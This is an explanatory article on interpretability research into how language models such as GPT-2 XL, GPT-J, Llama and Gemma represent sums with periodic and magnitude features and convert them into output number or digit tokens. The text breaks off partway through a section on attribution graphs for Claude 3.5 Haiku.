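# How language models turn an internal number into written digits

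## Numbers, tokens and the output layer of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a short run of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text 17+35=, a competent model continues with 52. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have examined several models partway through such sums and often found something that looks little like a written numeral. The model may represent the sum as a position on several circles, or as a rough size. Later layers then have to turn it into output tokens. Conversion is this change from the internal form of a numerical result to the form that selects output tokens.

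### From 17+35= to a list of scores

The models discussed here are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, splits 17+35= into the four tokens 17, +, 35 and =. The network then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Gemma 4 12B, the Google DeepMind model studied in *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), this vector has 3,840 entries and passes through 48 layers.

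From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes two updates and adds them in, which Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write as

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream after layer l. Because layers only ever add, information stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has room for many messages at once, since different layers can write to different directions of the same space.

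Attention moves information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number, called a neuron, through a non-linear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. Adding 17 and 35 requires both, because the model predicts the first token of the answer at the last token of the prompt, the = sign, whose embedding contains nothing about either number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. They found that a small set of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two operands to the = position, and MLP layers from 14 onwards combine them there.

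After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary item. Leaving aside a rescaling of the vector, the score or logit of token t is the dot product of its row w_t with the final state:

logit(t) = w_t · h

A further function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so each prediction involves 262,000 logits. Readout is the part of the computation that directly changes these logits.

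### One token for 453, or three

Which tokens need high scores depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Older tokenizers gave a number its own token if it appeared often enough. GPT-J has a token for every number from 0 to 361, and Pythia-6.9B, a similar model, has one for every number up to 557. *Tokenization counts* (2024) points out that, beyond that range, such tokenizers split numbers of the same length in different places.

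Two schemes, both more regular, have largely replaced this one. The first has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. OpenAI used it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models as also using it. The second scheme writes every number with single-digit tokens. Gemma 4 uses it, as does Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Among recent tokenizers, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports single digits in Qwen3.8 and groups of up to three in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

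| Answer | Llama 3 must print | Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 must print |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52, as one token | 5, then 2 |
| 453 | 453, as one token | 4, then 5, then 3 |
| 1453 | 145, then 3 | 1, then 4, then 5, then 3 |

Each "then" stands for a new prediction. After the model outputs 5, it appends the 5 to the text and computes the next token at the new last position, where attention can still use what the layers computed at the = sign.

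A single-token answer such as 453 has no visible digits. In Llama 3's vocabulary, as Cacioli (2026) records in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 9 is entry 24 and 10 is entry 605, and the network has to learn any relation between the two from text. Numbers above 999 are split into chunks, so a digit's place value can depend on what follows. The 5 in the token 145 is a units digit when 145 is the whole number and a tens digit in 1453. Dietz and Klakow (2025) encountered this problem in *IGC* when they attached a calculator module to Llama 3.1. The module had significant problems when they aligned digits from the right, but worked once they aligned them from the left. Giving each digit its own token avoids the ambiguity but makes token sequences longer. In a sample of mathematical web pages, Zhang and colleagues found that 14.9% of all Qwen3.8 tokens were digits.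 The choice between chunks and single digits also affects what models compute internally.

### Circles, helices and sizes

A periodic feature, or Fourier feature, is a pair of directions in the residual stream along which the state for a number n has the coordinates

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T).

Together they put n on a circle, and counting up goes around the circle once every T steps. The position on the circle gives only n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by the period T. Zhou and colleagues found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pretrained models. Kantamneni and Tegmark use these three periods and a fourth, 100. The four circles give the following for the number 52:

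| Period T | 52 mod T | Angle of 52 | Angle between neighbouring integers | Numbers from 0 to 999 with the same residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 180° | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° | 200 |
| 10 | 2 | 72° | 36° | 100 |
| 100 | 52 | 187.2° | 3.6° | 10 |

The remainders for periods 2 and 5 already determine the one for period 10, since 2 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. So the short periods give the units digit, which leaves a hundred candidates (2, 12, 22 and so on up to 992). An exact angle on the circle with period 100 would identify any sum below 100, but 52 and 53 are only 3.6° apart there, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. On the circle with period 2 they are 180° apart. Long periods are therefore useful for approximate size and short ones for distinguishing neighbouring numbers. In GPT-2 XL, waves of both kinds add up to a peak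 at the right number token.

A periodic pattern in the vectors does not guarantee that a network can recover the residue. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear classifier could recover n mod 10 from them no better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, differences among numbers with the same last digit obscured the differences between last digits.

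A helix combines several periodic features with one direction that grows linearly in n. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the state for n as C·B(n)ᵀ, with

B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/T_k), sin(2πn/T_k)].

The curve would be an ordinary coil if it had a single period. With the four periods, B(n) has nine entries, and the matrix C maps them into the thousands of dimensions of the residual stream.

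A magnitude feature gives the approximate size of a number and makes no attempt at its last digit. The simplest kind is a direction w with a constant b such that

w · h + b ≈ log₂ n.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted this formula to several models with seven to eight billion parameters. They recovered numbers from the best layer of Mistral-7B with a median relative error of 2.3% on uniform synthetic prompts and about 19% on scientific papers. An error of 2.3% on 453 is about 10, which is small enough to determine the leading 4 but not the final 3. When two numbers were less than about 15% apart, comparing their predicted sizes identified the larger one no better than chance.

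Other studies have found that models represent size on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the two findings are compatible, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. Individual neurons can also track size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) plots two such neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, one whose activity peaks near 18 and one whose activity changes in a single direction as the number grows. Each neuron's curves for numerals and spelled-out number words nearly coincide, so these neurons track the quantity rather than a particular token.

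### What conversion has to compute

Written numerals require something that none of these features supplies directly. Counting from the right and starting at zero, digit k of a whole number n is

d_k(n) = floor(n / 10ᵏ) mod 10,

where floor means rounding down. For 453 this gives d₀ = 3, d₁ = 45 mod 10 = 5 and d₂ = 4.

The units digit of n is n mod 10, so it repeats every ten numbers, and a model with a clean period-10 feature only needs to map each of ten angles to a digit token. The leading digit depends on magnitude thresholds. For example, it is 4 from 400 to 499 and changes to 5 at 500. An estimate of 450 ± 20 is therefore enough to determine the leading digit, but an estimate of 499 ± 2 is not, despite being ten times as precise, because its range includes 500. Middle digits depend on both periodicity and thresholds, since the tens digit repeats every hundred numbers and changes at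 every multiple of ten. A model that writes one digit per token must also get the number's length right, because the first token is the tens digit for 52 and the hundreds digit for 453.

In addition, a carry links the columns. If a_k and b_k are the digits of the two operands and c_k is the amount carried into column k, with c₀ = 0, then

d_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10 and c_{k+1} = floor((a_k + b_k + c_k) / 10).

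In 17+35, the units add to 7 + 5 = 12, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1. The tens then add to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Someone adding on paper works from right to left, so they know each carry before they add the next column. Gemma and Qwen write the answer from left to right, so their first digit depends on a column they have not yet written. For example, 17+32 is 49, but 17+33 is 50. A carry can also change the length of the answer, since 457+542 is 999 and 457+543 is 1000.

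Writing 453 is a different task for Llama 3, which has to give one of its thousand number tokens the highest score. In principle, the network could do this without representing any digit separately.

### Why sums suit this kind of experiment

With a sum, the experimenter knows the right answer and can work out what it should become after any change to the inputs. When a model continues a story, nobody can list the correct next words or name the word that should have appeared if one internal quantity had been different. Arithmetic problems are also easy to produce. Even with sums of at most 99, Juan and colleagues had 5,050 addition problems. They could also use different problems with the same answer, such as 17+35 and 91−39, which both make 52, and present them as text or as an image.

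In a model with digit tokens, ten rows of the unembedding determine which digit comes next. Juan and colleagues subtract the average of the ten rows from each, because a change that raises all ten scores equally does not affect which digit scores highest. The ten remainders sum to zero and therefore span at most nine dimensions. That leaves 3,831 dimensions of Gemma 4 12B's residual stream in which a number can be stored without directly favouring one digit over another. An experimenter can therefore distinguish a number that is ready to be output from one in some other form, which is hard to do when the possible outputs include the whole vocabulary.

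### Probes, patching and causal subspaces

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, trained to predict a quantity from a network's hidden states while the network's own weights stay fixed. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used probes to search Llama-3.1-8B for periodic features of the sum a+b. For each period T up to 150, they trained one linear probe to output sin(2π(a+b)/T) from the hidden state at the answer position and another to output the cosine. They could reliably recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A successful linear probe shows that the information is present at that layer in a form a linear formula can extract, but not whether later layers use it. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so accuracy alone does not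 identify which direction the model relies on, if any. Yuchi and colleagues list the same limitation for their magnitude probes. A failed linear probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a non-linear form.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a vector by replacing it during the computation. For example, the clean prompt might be 17+35= and the corrupted prompt 24+35=. The experimenter runs both, then reruns the corrupted prompt with the vector at its first number replaced by the one from the clean run. If the logit of 52 rises, the vector carries something that the model uses to reach 52. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure the effect as the logit of the clean answer after the patch minus its logit in the corrupted run, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. In GPT-J, patching in the full vector raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer.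 Patching in only the helix that they had fitted to that vector raised it by up to 7.21, which is far better evidence that the model uses the helix than a close fit would be.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a vector from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when two components both carry the sum, because either may be sufficient and neither necessary. Patching a whole vector also shows where information is without revealing its format. For example, copying the state at the = sign after the final layer always carries over the next token, whatever form the number had earlier.

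A causal subspace narrows the patch to a few directions. The method for finding one is distributed alignment search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. It uses the interchange formula

h' = h + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh).

Here h is the state in the prompt under study, h_donor is the state at the same place in another prompt, and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Rᵀh lists h's k coordinates in the subspace. The formula replaces those coordinates with the donor's and leaves the part of h perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Experimenters freeze the model and find R by gradient descent, so that each swap produces the answer their hypothesis predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Juan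 and colleagues chose k = 22 for Gemma 4 12B, and they count a swap as successful only if the model then writes the complete number correctly.

Swaps can distinguish between rival hypotheses because the predicted answer depends on the hypothesis. Suppose the prompt is 17+35= and the donor is 24+61=. If the subspace holds the sum, the model should print 85 after the swap. If it holds only the first operand, the model should print 59, which is 24+35.

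High interchange accuracy shows that these directions can control the answer as hypothesized, but it does not assign a meaning to any single column of R. Rotating the columns within the subspace turns R into RQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and leaves the swap unchanged because RQ(RQ)ᵀ = RRᵀ. Researchers also dispute whether the control is genuine. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) recounts the objection that a swap may change the output by activating a parallel pathway that the model does not normally use for the task, and the reply that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps.

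The size of an effect can also mislead. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, observe that copying a learned subspace often changes the output more than copying the entire state that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state raises a score by 4 and the learned part raises it by 6, the remainder must lower it by about 2. Training that rewards a large effect will tend to select such parts, whether or not they isolate the number more cleanly. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect is a baseline for judging how much of a learned subspace's effect comes from the network and how much from the training that found the subspace.

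## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: periodic features read out as one number token

Two studies introduced the idea that a language model trained on ordinary text uses periodic features to add numbers and choose the answer token. Zhou and colleagues published in June 2024 and worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Kantamneni and Tegmark published in February 2025 and studied GPT-J. Both studies used sums small enough for every answer to be a single token, so the model converts its internal number into digits by giving one number token the highest score among several hundred. Zhou and colleagues examine what each layer adds to these scores, while Kantamneni and Tegmark examine what form the number has in the hidden states before it affects the scores.

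### Waves in the scores of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has a separate token for every whole number up to 520, so Zhou and colleagues chose operands from 0 to 260. They phrased each problem in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 27,400 problems. The model then answered 99.74% of 3,420 held-out problems correctly.

Zhou and colleagues followed the answer through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was rarely right but often within 10 of the right answer. They conclude that the model computes the sum in stages. If it had memorized the answers, it could produce each one at a particular layer, as happens when a single MLP maps a country to its capital.

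The logit lens also works on a single layer's output because, apart from the final rescaling, the logits are a sum of the layers' contributions. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention output of layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Most MLP layers also raised the scores of numbers close to 108, whatever their last digit.

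A Fourier transform rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves with periods 520, 520/2, 520/3 and so on. Over the whole test set and the last 15 layers, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in both attention and MLP layers. Only the MLP layers had strong long waves.

A period of 2.5 may look odd for whole numbers, but it sharpens the choice of a remainder. If d is the distance between a candidate and the answer, the expression

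1 + 2cos(2πd/5) + 2cos(2πd/2.5)

equals 5 when d is a multiple of 5 and 0 for every other whole number. With the period-5 wave alone, candidates one step away would keep part of their score. Singling out a last digit in the same way takes the periods 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and these are the five that Zhou and colleagues found after fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on multiplication instead.

In the example of 108, the five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108, although the longest, with period 520, peaks slightly away from it. Zhou and colleagues also ran the model with only one wave left in every layer's output. With period 2 alone, the answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. With period 520 alone, about 96.5% of the answers were wrong, but they were scattered around the right number in a bell curve.

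### Four cosines and the number 52

A small calculation shows how a few waves can identify a number. It is an illustration with equal weights, not a measurement, and a trained model may weight its waves quite differently. Suppose the answer is 52, the periods are the 2, 5, 10 and 100 of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, and every candidate n receives the score

s(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 52)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10, 100.

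| Candidate n | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score s(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 53 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 57 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.05 |
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.81 |
| 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With period 100 alone, the scores for 52 and 53 differ by only 0.002. Adding the three short periods widens the gap to 2.88. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the same point in its explainer *a geometric calculator* using 17, which parity helps to distinguish from 16 and 18.

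After 52, the highest-scoring numbers below 100 are 62 and 42. They have the same remainders as 52 for all three short periods and score only 0.19 lower on the long one. If a model works like this, its wrong answers should typically be off by exactly 10.

152 ties with 52 because 100 is a multiple of all four periods. In GPT-2 XL, where candidates go up to 520, 252, 352 and 452 would also tie, so the model needs longer waves. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 52 falls to 0.35 at 152, which is enough to break the tie.

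The formula also shows that conversion could in principle be very simple. For a sum m and a candidate n,

cos(2π(n − m)/T) = cos(2πn/T)·cos(2πm/T) + sin(2πn/T)·sin(2πm/T).

The right-hand side is the dot product of a pair of coordinates for n and a pair for m. Suppose the residual stream holds the pairs for m, and the unembedding row of each number token n has the matching pairs along the same directions. Then the product w_n · h gives the score s(n), so the unembedding does the whole conversion in one multiplication, and no layer has to work out a digit or a threshold.

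### Filtering out the long and the short waves

To test whether the model needs the waves found in the scores, Zhou and colleagues removed them. They replaced each attention or MLP output with the nearest vector whose contribution to the number logits had no waves in a chosen band, then let the model continue. They set the boundary between short and long periods at 10.4, so 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 count as short. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74%.

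| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above 10.4) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short (period 10.4 or less) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Removing long waves lowers accuracy mostly when it is done in the MLP layers, and removing short ones mostly when it is done in the attention layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore assign the approximate size of the answer mainly to the MLPs and its remainders mainly to attention. The division is not strict, because the MLP layers also contribute to the remainders. Accuracy is 78.36% when short waves are filtered out of attention alone, and it falls to 27.08% when they are filtered out of the MLP layers as well.

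Removing long waves from the MLPs produced errors that were multiples of 10, so the model still got the last digit right but was wrong about the number's size. Removing short waves from attention produced only errors smaller than 6. The four cosines show the same pattern. Leaving out period 100 makes 52, 62 and 72 tie at a score of 3, and leaving out the three short periods makes 52 almost indistinguishable from 53.

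Zhou and colleagues define every wave by its effect on the logits, so their filters change only the directions that the unembedding reads. A layer may also pass the sum to later layers along other directions, which the filters would leave unchanged. The experiments show that GPT-2 XL's readout consists of waves, but they provide little evidence about the form of the number before the readout.

### Number embeddings learned before any arithmetic training

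The periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 also stand out in GPT-2 XL's number embeddings. To find out whether they matter, Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the addition problems from random weights. This model reached 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its logits showed these periods. Its answers were always within 2 of the correct sum, as one would expect of a model that estimates size without checking remainders.

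They then intervened on the embeddings of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Trained from random weights, the model solved only 53.95% of the test problems. When they gave it the pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and started all other weights at random, it solved 100% in each of five runs, and periodic waves appeared in the outputs of most layers. This is strong evidence that the pretrained vectors contain something useful for addition. It is less clear where they help, because GPT-2 models normally use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. If this one did, the fixed vectors were also the rows that score the answers, and a simple readout requires periodic rows like these.

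Later work made the waves in the embeddings look less remarkable. In 2026 Fu and colleagues, including the whole GPT-2 XL study team, found the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a text collection. They also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies the same. Its embeddings still had the peaks, but a linear classifier could no longer recover remainders from the embeddings. This model was also much slower to learn to add six- and nine-digit numbers than one trained on the original text. Pretrained embeddings therefore probably help because they contain usable remainders, not because they have the peaks.

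Zhou and colleagues also looked for the waves in models they had not fine-tuned. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, four solved examples in the prompt. The short waves in the last 15 layers again had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the models answered wrongly, they were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. The same was true of all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not inspect. The error counts alone are weak evidence, because a model that computed each digit separately would also be off by a multiple of 10 whenever it got only the tens digit wrong.

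### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the hidden states of GPT-J while it solved a + b for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that it adds in four steps:

1. At the token of each operand, the residual stream represents the number as a helix.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves both helices to the last token of the prompt.
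3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with help from a few attention heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads use this helix to raise the score of the answer token.

They call this the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described the same kind of computation in 2023 in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number. The algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle, like moving a clock hand forward. On the circle with period 10, 17 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, their angles are 61.2° and 126°, which add up to 187.2°, the position of 52. The model doesn't need to carry from the units to the tens, because adding angles on the period-100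 circle adds the whole numbers rather than their separate digits.

A network that stores cosines and sines, not angles, can get the same result from the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models add with circles because adding lengths along a line would not be precise enough. The circle with period 2, for example, tolerates far more noise than a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). But when they added numbers by adding their positions on this line and choosing the nearest number, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

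### Testing the helix against other shapes

A helix with nine coordinates can fit many sets of points, so Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with two other nine-coordinate descriptions of the state at the number's token. One used the first nine principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and the other used a polynomial in a up to the ninth power. Only the helix assumes circles. They tested each fit by activation patching. The table gives the rise in the clean answer's logit at the best layer, with the complete state for comparison.

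| Task | Complete state | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix works better than both alternatives. It still worked when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it to patch in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the shape is not flexible enough to work for anything. Deleting the helix's directions from the state harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

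On the last three tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, so GPT-J's number representations contain something useful that the helix leaves out. For the equation x − a = 0, the helix recovers only 4.56 of 6.70, even though the model only has to repeat a. Perhaps repeating a number relies partly on a record of which token it was, which the helix's circles would not capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used the same method to fit a helix for a + b at the last token of the prompt, where the model must hold the sum. At some layers, the helix's nine coordinates restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. This is their main evidence that GPT-J constructs a helix for the sum rather than only representing the two operands separately.

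### A change of role at layer 19

Kantamneni and Tegmark measured two effects for each component to separate building the helix from using it. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when they patch the component's output and let all later layers respond. The direct effect is the change when only the unembedding receives the patched output and later layers run as before. A ratio of direct to total effect near 1 means the component acts directly on the logits, while a ratio near 0 means it acts through later components.

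Eleven of GPT-J's 28 MLP layers, all from layer 14 onwards, account for 95% of the MLPs' combined effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b describes their outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret layers 14 to 18 as building the helix and layers 19 to 27 as translating it into the answer token. If they are right, conversion in GPT-J begins at about layer 19 and takes up the last third of the network.

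The attention heads follow the same order. GPT-J has 448 of them, and the 20 most important produce 83.9% of their combined effect. Eleven of the 20 carry the operands' helices to the last token. Four more, in layers 15 to 18, handle both the operands and the sum. The other five, one in layer 19 and the rest in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token itself and take their input mostly from earlier MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the output of these five as a helix for a + b that acts only on the logits. For at least part of the conversion, then, the unembedding seems to score tokens directly from a helix, using a dot product like the one in the cosine example.

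MLPs contribute far more to the scores than these heads do, and to understand them the researchers went down to single neurons. They selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed all others at their average values. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. They then modelled the input of each selected neuron, the number it receives before its non-linear function, as

N(a, b) = Σ_t [c_t·t + Σ_T c_{T,t}·cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)],

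where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The constants c and d give the strength and the shift of each wave, and there are 27 of them for each neuron. With these formulas in place of the neurons' real inputs, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

As expected, the fitted constants give the most weight to the waves in a and b up to layer 18, and to the waves in a + b from layer 19 onwards. Of the roughly 700 neurons with the largest direct effect on the answer, 84% lie after layer 18. This evidence supports the claim that late neurons respond to a helix of the sum, but it concerns only their inputs, and conversion also depends on their outputs.

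### Answers that are wrong by ten

GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 problems right. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% were too small by 10 and 27.9% too large by 10, the mistakes expected from the cosine example. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix, or it might build the helix correctly but make a mistake converting it into token scores.

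A statistical test found no tendency for answers that are 10 too small to occur mainly when the units digits add up to 10 or more, which is the pattern that failed carrying should produce. The researchers therefore rejected that explanation and suspect the readout. The final logits partly support this. Their strongest wave usually has period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also score highly. The logits also slope downwards towards larger numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too small than too large.

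Even without a carry problem, the helix could still be inaccurate. Suppose that in the cosine example the three short waves correctly peak at 52, but the state is slightly off on the long circle, so the period-100 wave peaks at 58. Then 62 scores 3.97 and 52 scores 3.93, so the answer is 10 too large even though the readout works perfectly. To tell a bad helix from a bad readout, one would have to measure the angle on the long circle in problems that GPT-J gets wrong. The patching experiments don't include this test, because Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them only on problems that the model solves.

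### How far the Clock account extends

The researchers also could not isolate the step that gives the algorithm its name. They showed that the model turns helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, but they did not find neurons that compute the products in the trigonometric identities. Some one-layer transformers add with a different procedure, called the Pizza algorithm, and GPT-J might combine several methods. Feucht and colleagues later got closer to the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, where they identified 28 neurons that write to periodic features of the sum.

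Kantamneni and Tegmark's own evidence is also weakest for Llama-3.1-8B. The model solves 98.0% of the problems, far more than GPT-J, but patching in a helix for a + b has less effect on it than on GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They suspect the reason is its gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron values together and might allow other methods of addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of simple heuristics and no general algorithm.

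Both studies are limited by their use of single-token answers, because the cosine score does not depend on 52 being written with a 5 and a 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model with a token for each digit, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need additional steps. Periodic features may also matter less in such models. Juan and colleagues recovered only 23% of their causal effect from the most periodic directions in Gemma 4 12B, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

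### From the helix to the token scores

The last step of the Clock account is the least understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the logit lens to see which number tokens' scores each late neuron raises or lowers. The patterns were periodic, and a neuron that responds mainly to the period-10 part of the sum often changed the scores with period 10 too. This resembles the simple readout, in which each wave in the hidden state becomes the same wave in the scores. But the patterns were too complicated for simple trigonometric functions to describe, and Kantamneni and Tegmark give no formula for how hundreds of them add up to a peak at the right token.

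It is also unclear why GPT-J would need so many layers for this. If its unembedding rows had the right periodic coordinates, one multiplication would be enough, and the five late attention heads suggest that such a route exists. Yet most of the direct effect comes from the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, whose outputs fit the helix less well than the outputs of the layers before them. These MLPs may be strengthening some waves and correcting others, or translating the helix into directions that suit the unembedding better. The experiments do not show which.

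A copy of the four circles cannot be the whole mechanism, because it leaves 52 and 152 tied. Sums in this task go up to 198, so GPT-J has to choose between the two, and the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't distinguish them. The helix also has a linear coordinate that does, but it is of little use in a plain dot product. If the unembedding rows also grew in proportion to n, the product would be largest for the largest number, whatever the sum. Some other step has to turn "about 50" into a preference for tokens below 100.

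The late neurons may be separating 52 from 152. A period of 200 is surprisingly common in their effects on the scores, although the helix fitted to their inputs has no such period. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this period separates the numbers below 100 from those above. A wave with period 200 that peaks at 52 is lowest at 152, so adding it to the cosine score would give 52 a score of 5 and 152 a score of 3. It is not known how the neurons would produce this wave from a linear coordinate and four circles with shorter periods.

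## Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3-8B: partial clues combined at the output

In the Clock account, GPT-J builds one representation of the sum and then translates it into a token. Other researchers describe addition without any such representation. In their account, many components of the model each respond to a partial clue about the answer, such as that it ends in 5 or is close to 92. Each component raises the scores of all the number tokens that fit its clue, and the right token gets the highest score because it fits the clues best. If their account is complete, the model never has a finished sum to convert into a token.

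The evidence comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and Llama-3-8B. All the answers here are again single tokens.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36+59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The transcoder has 30 million units called features. Its training penalizes activity, so only about 235 features are active on an average token. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

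An attribution graph shows how the active features affect each other and the output on one prompt. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. This simple addition works because the researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values they have on that prompt. They then remove the less important arrows and group similar features by hand.

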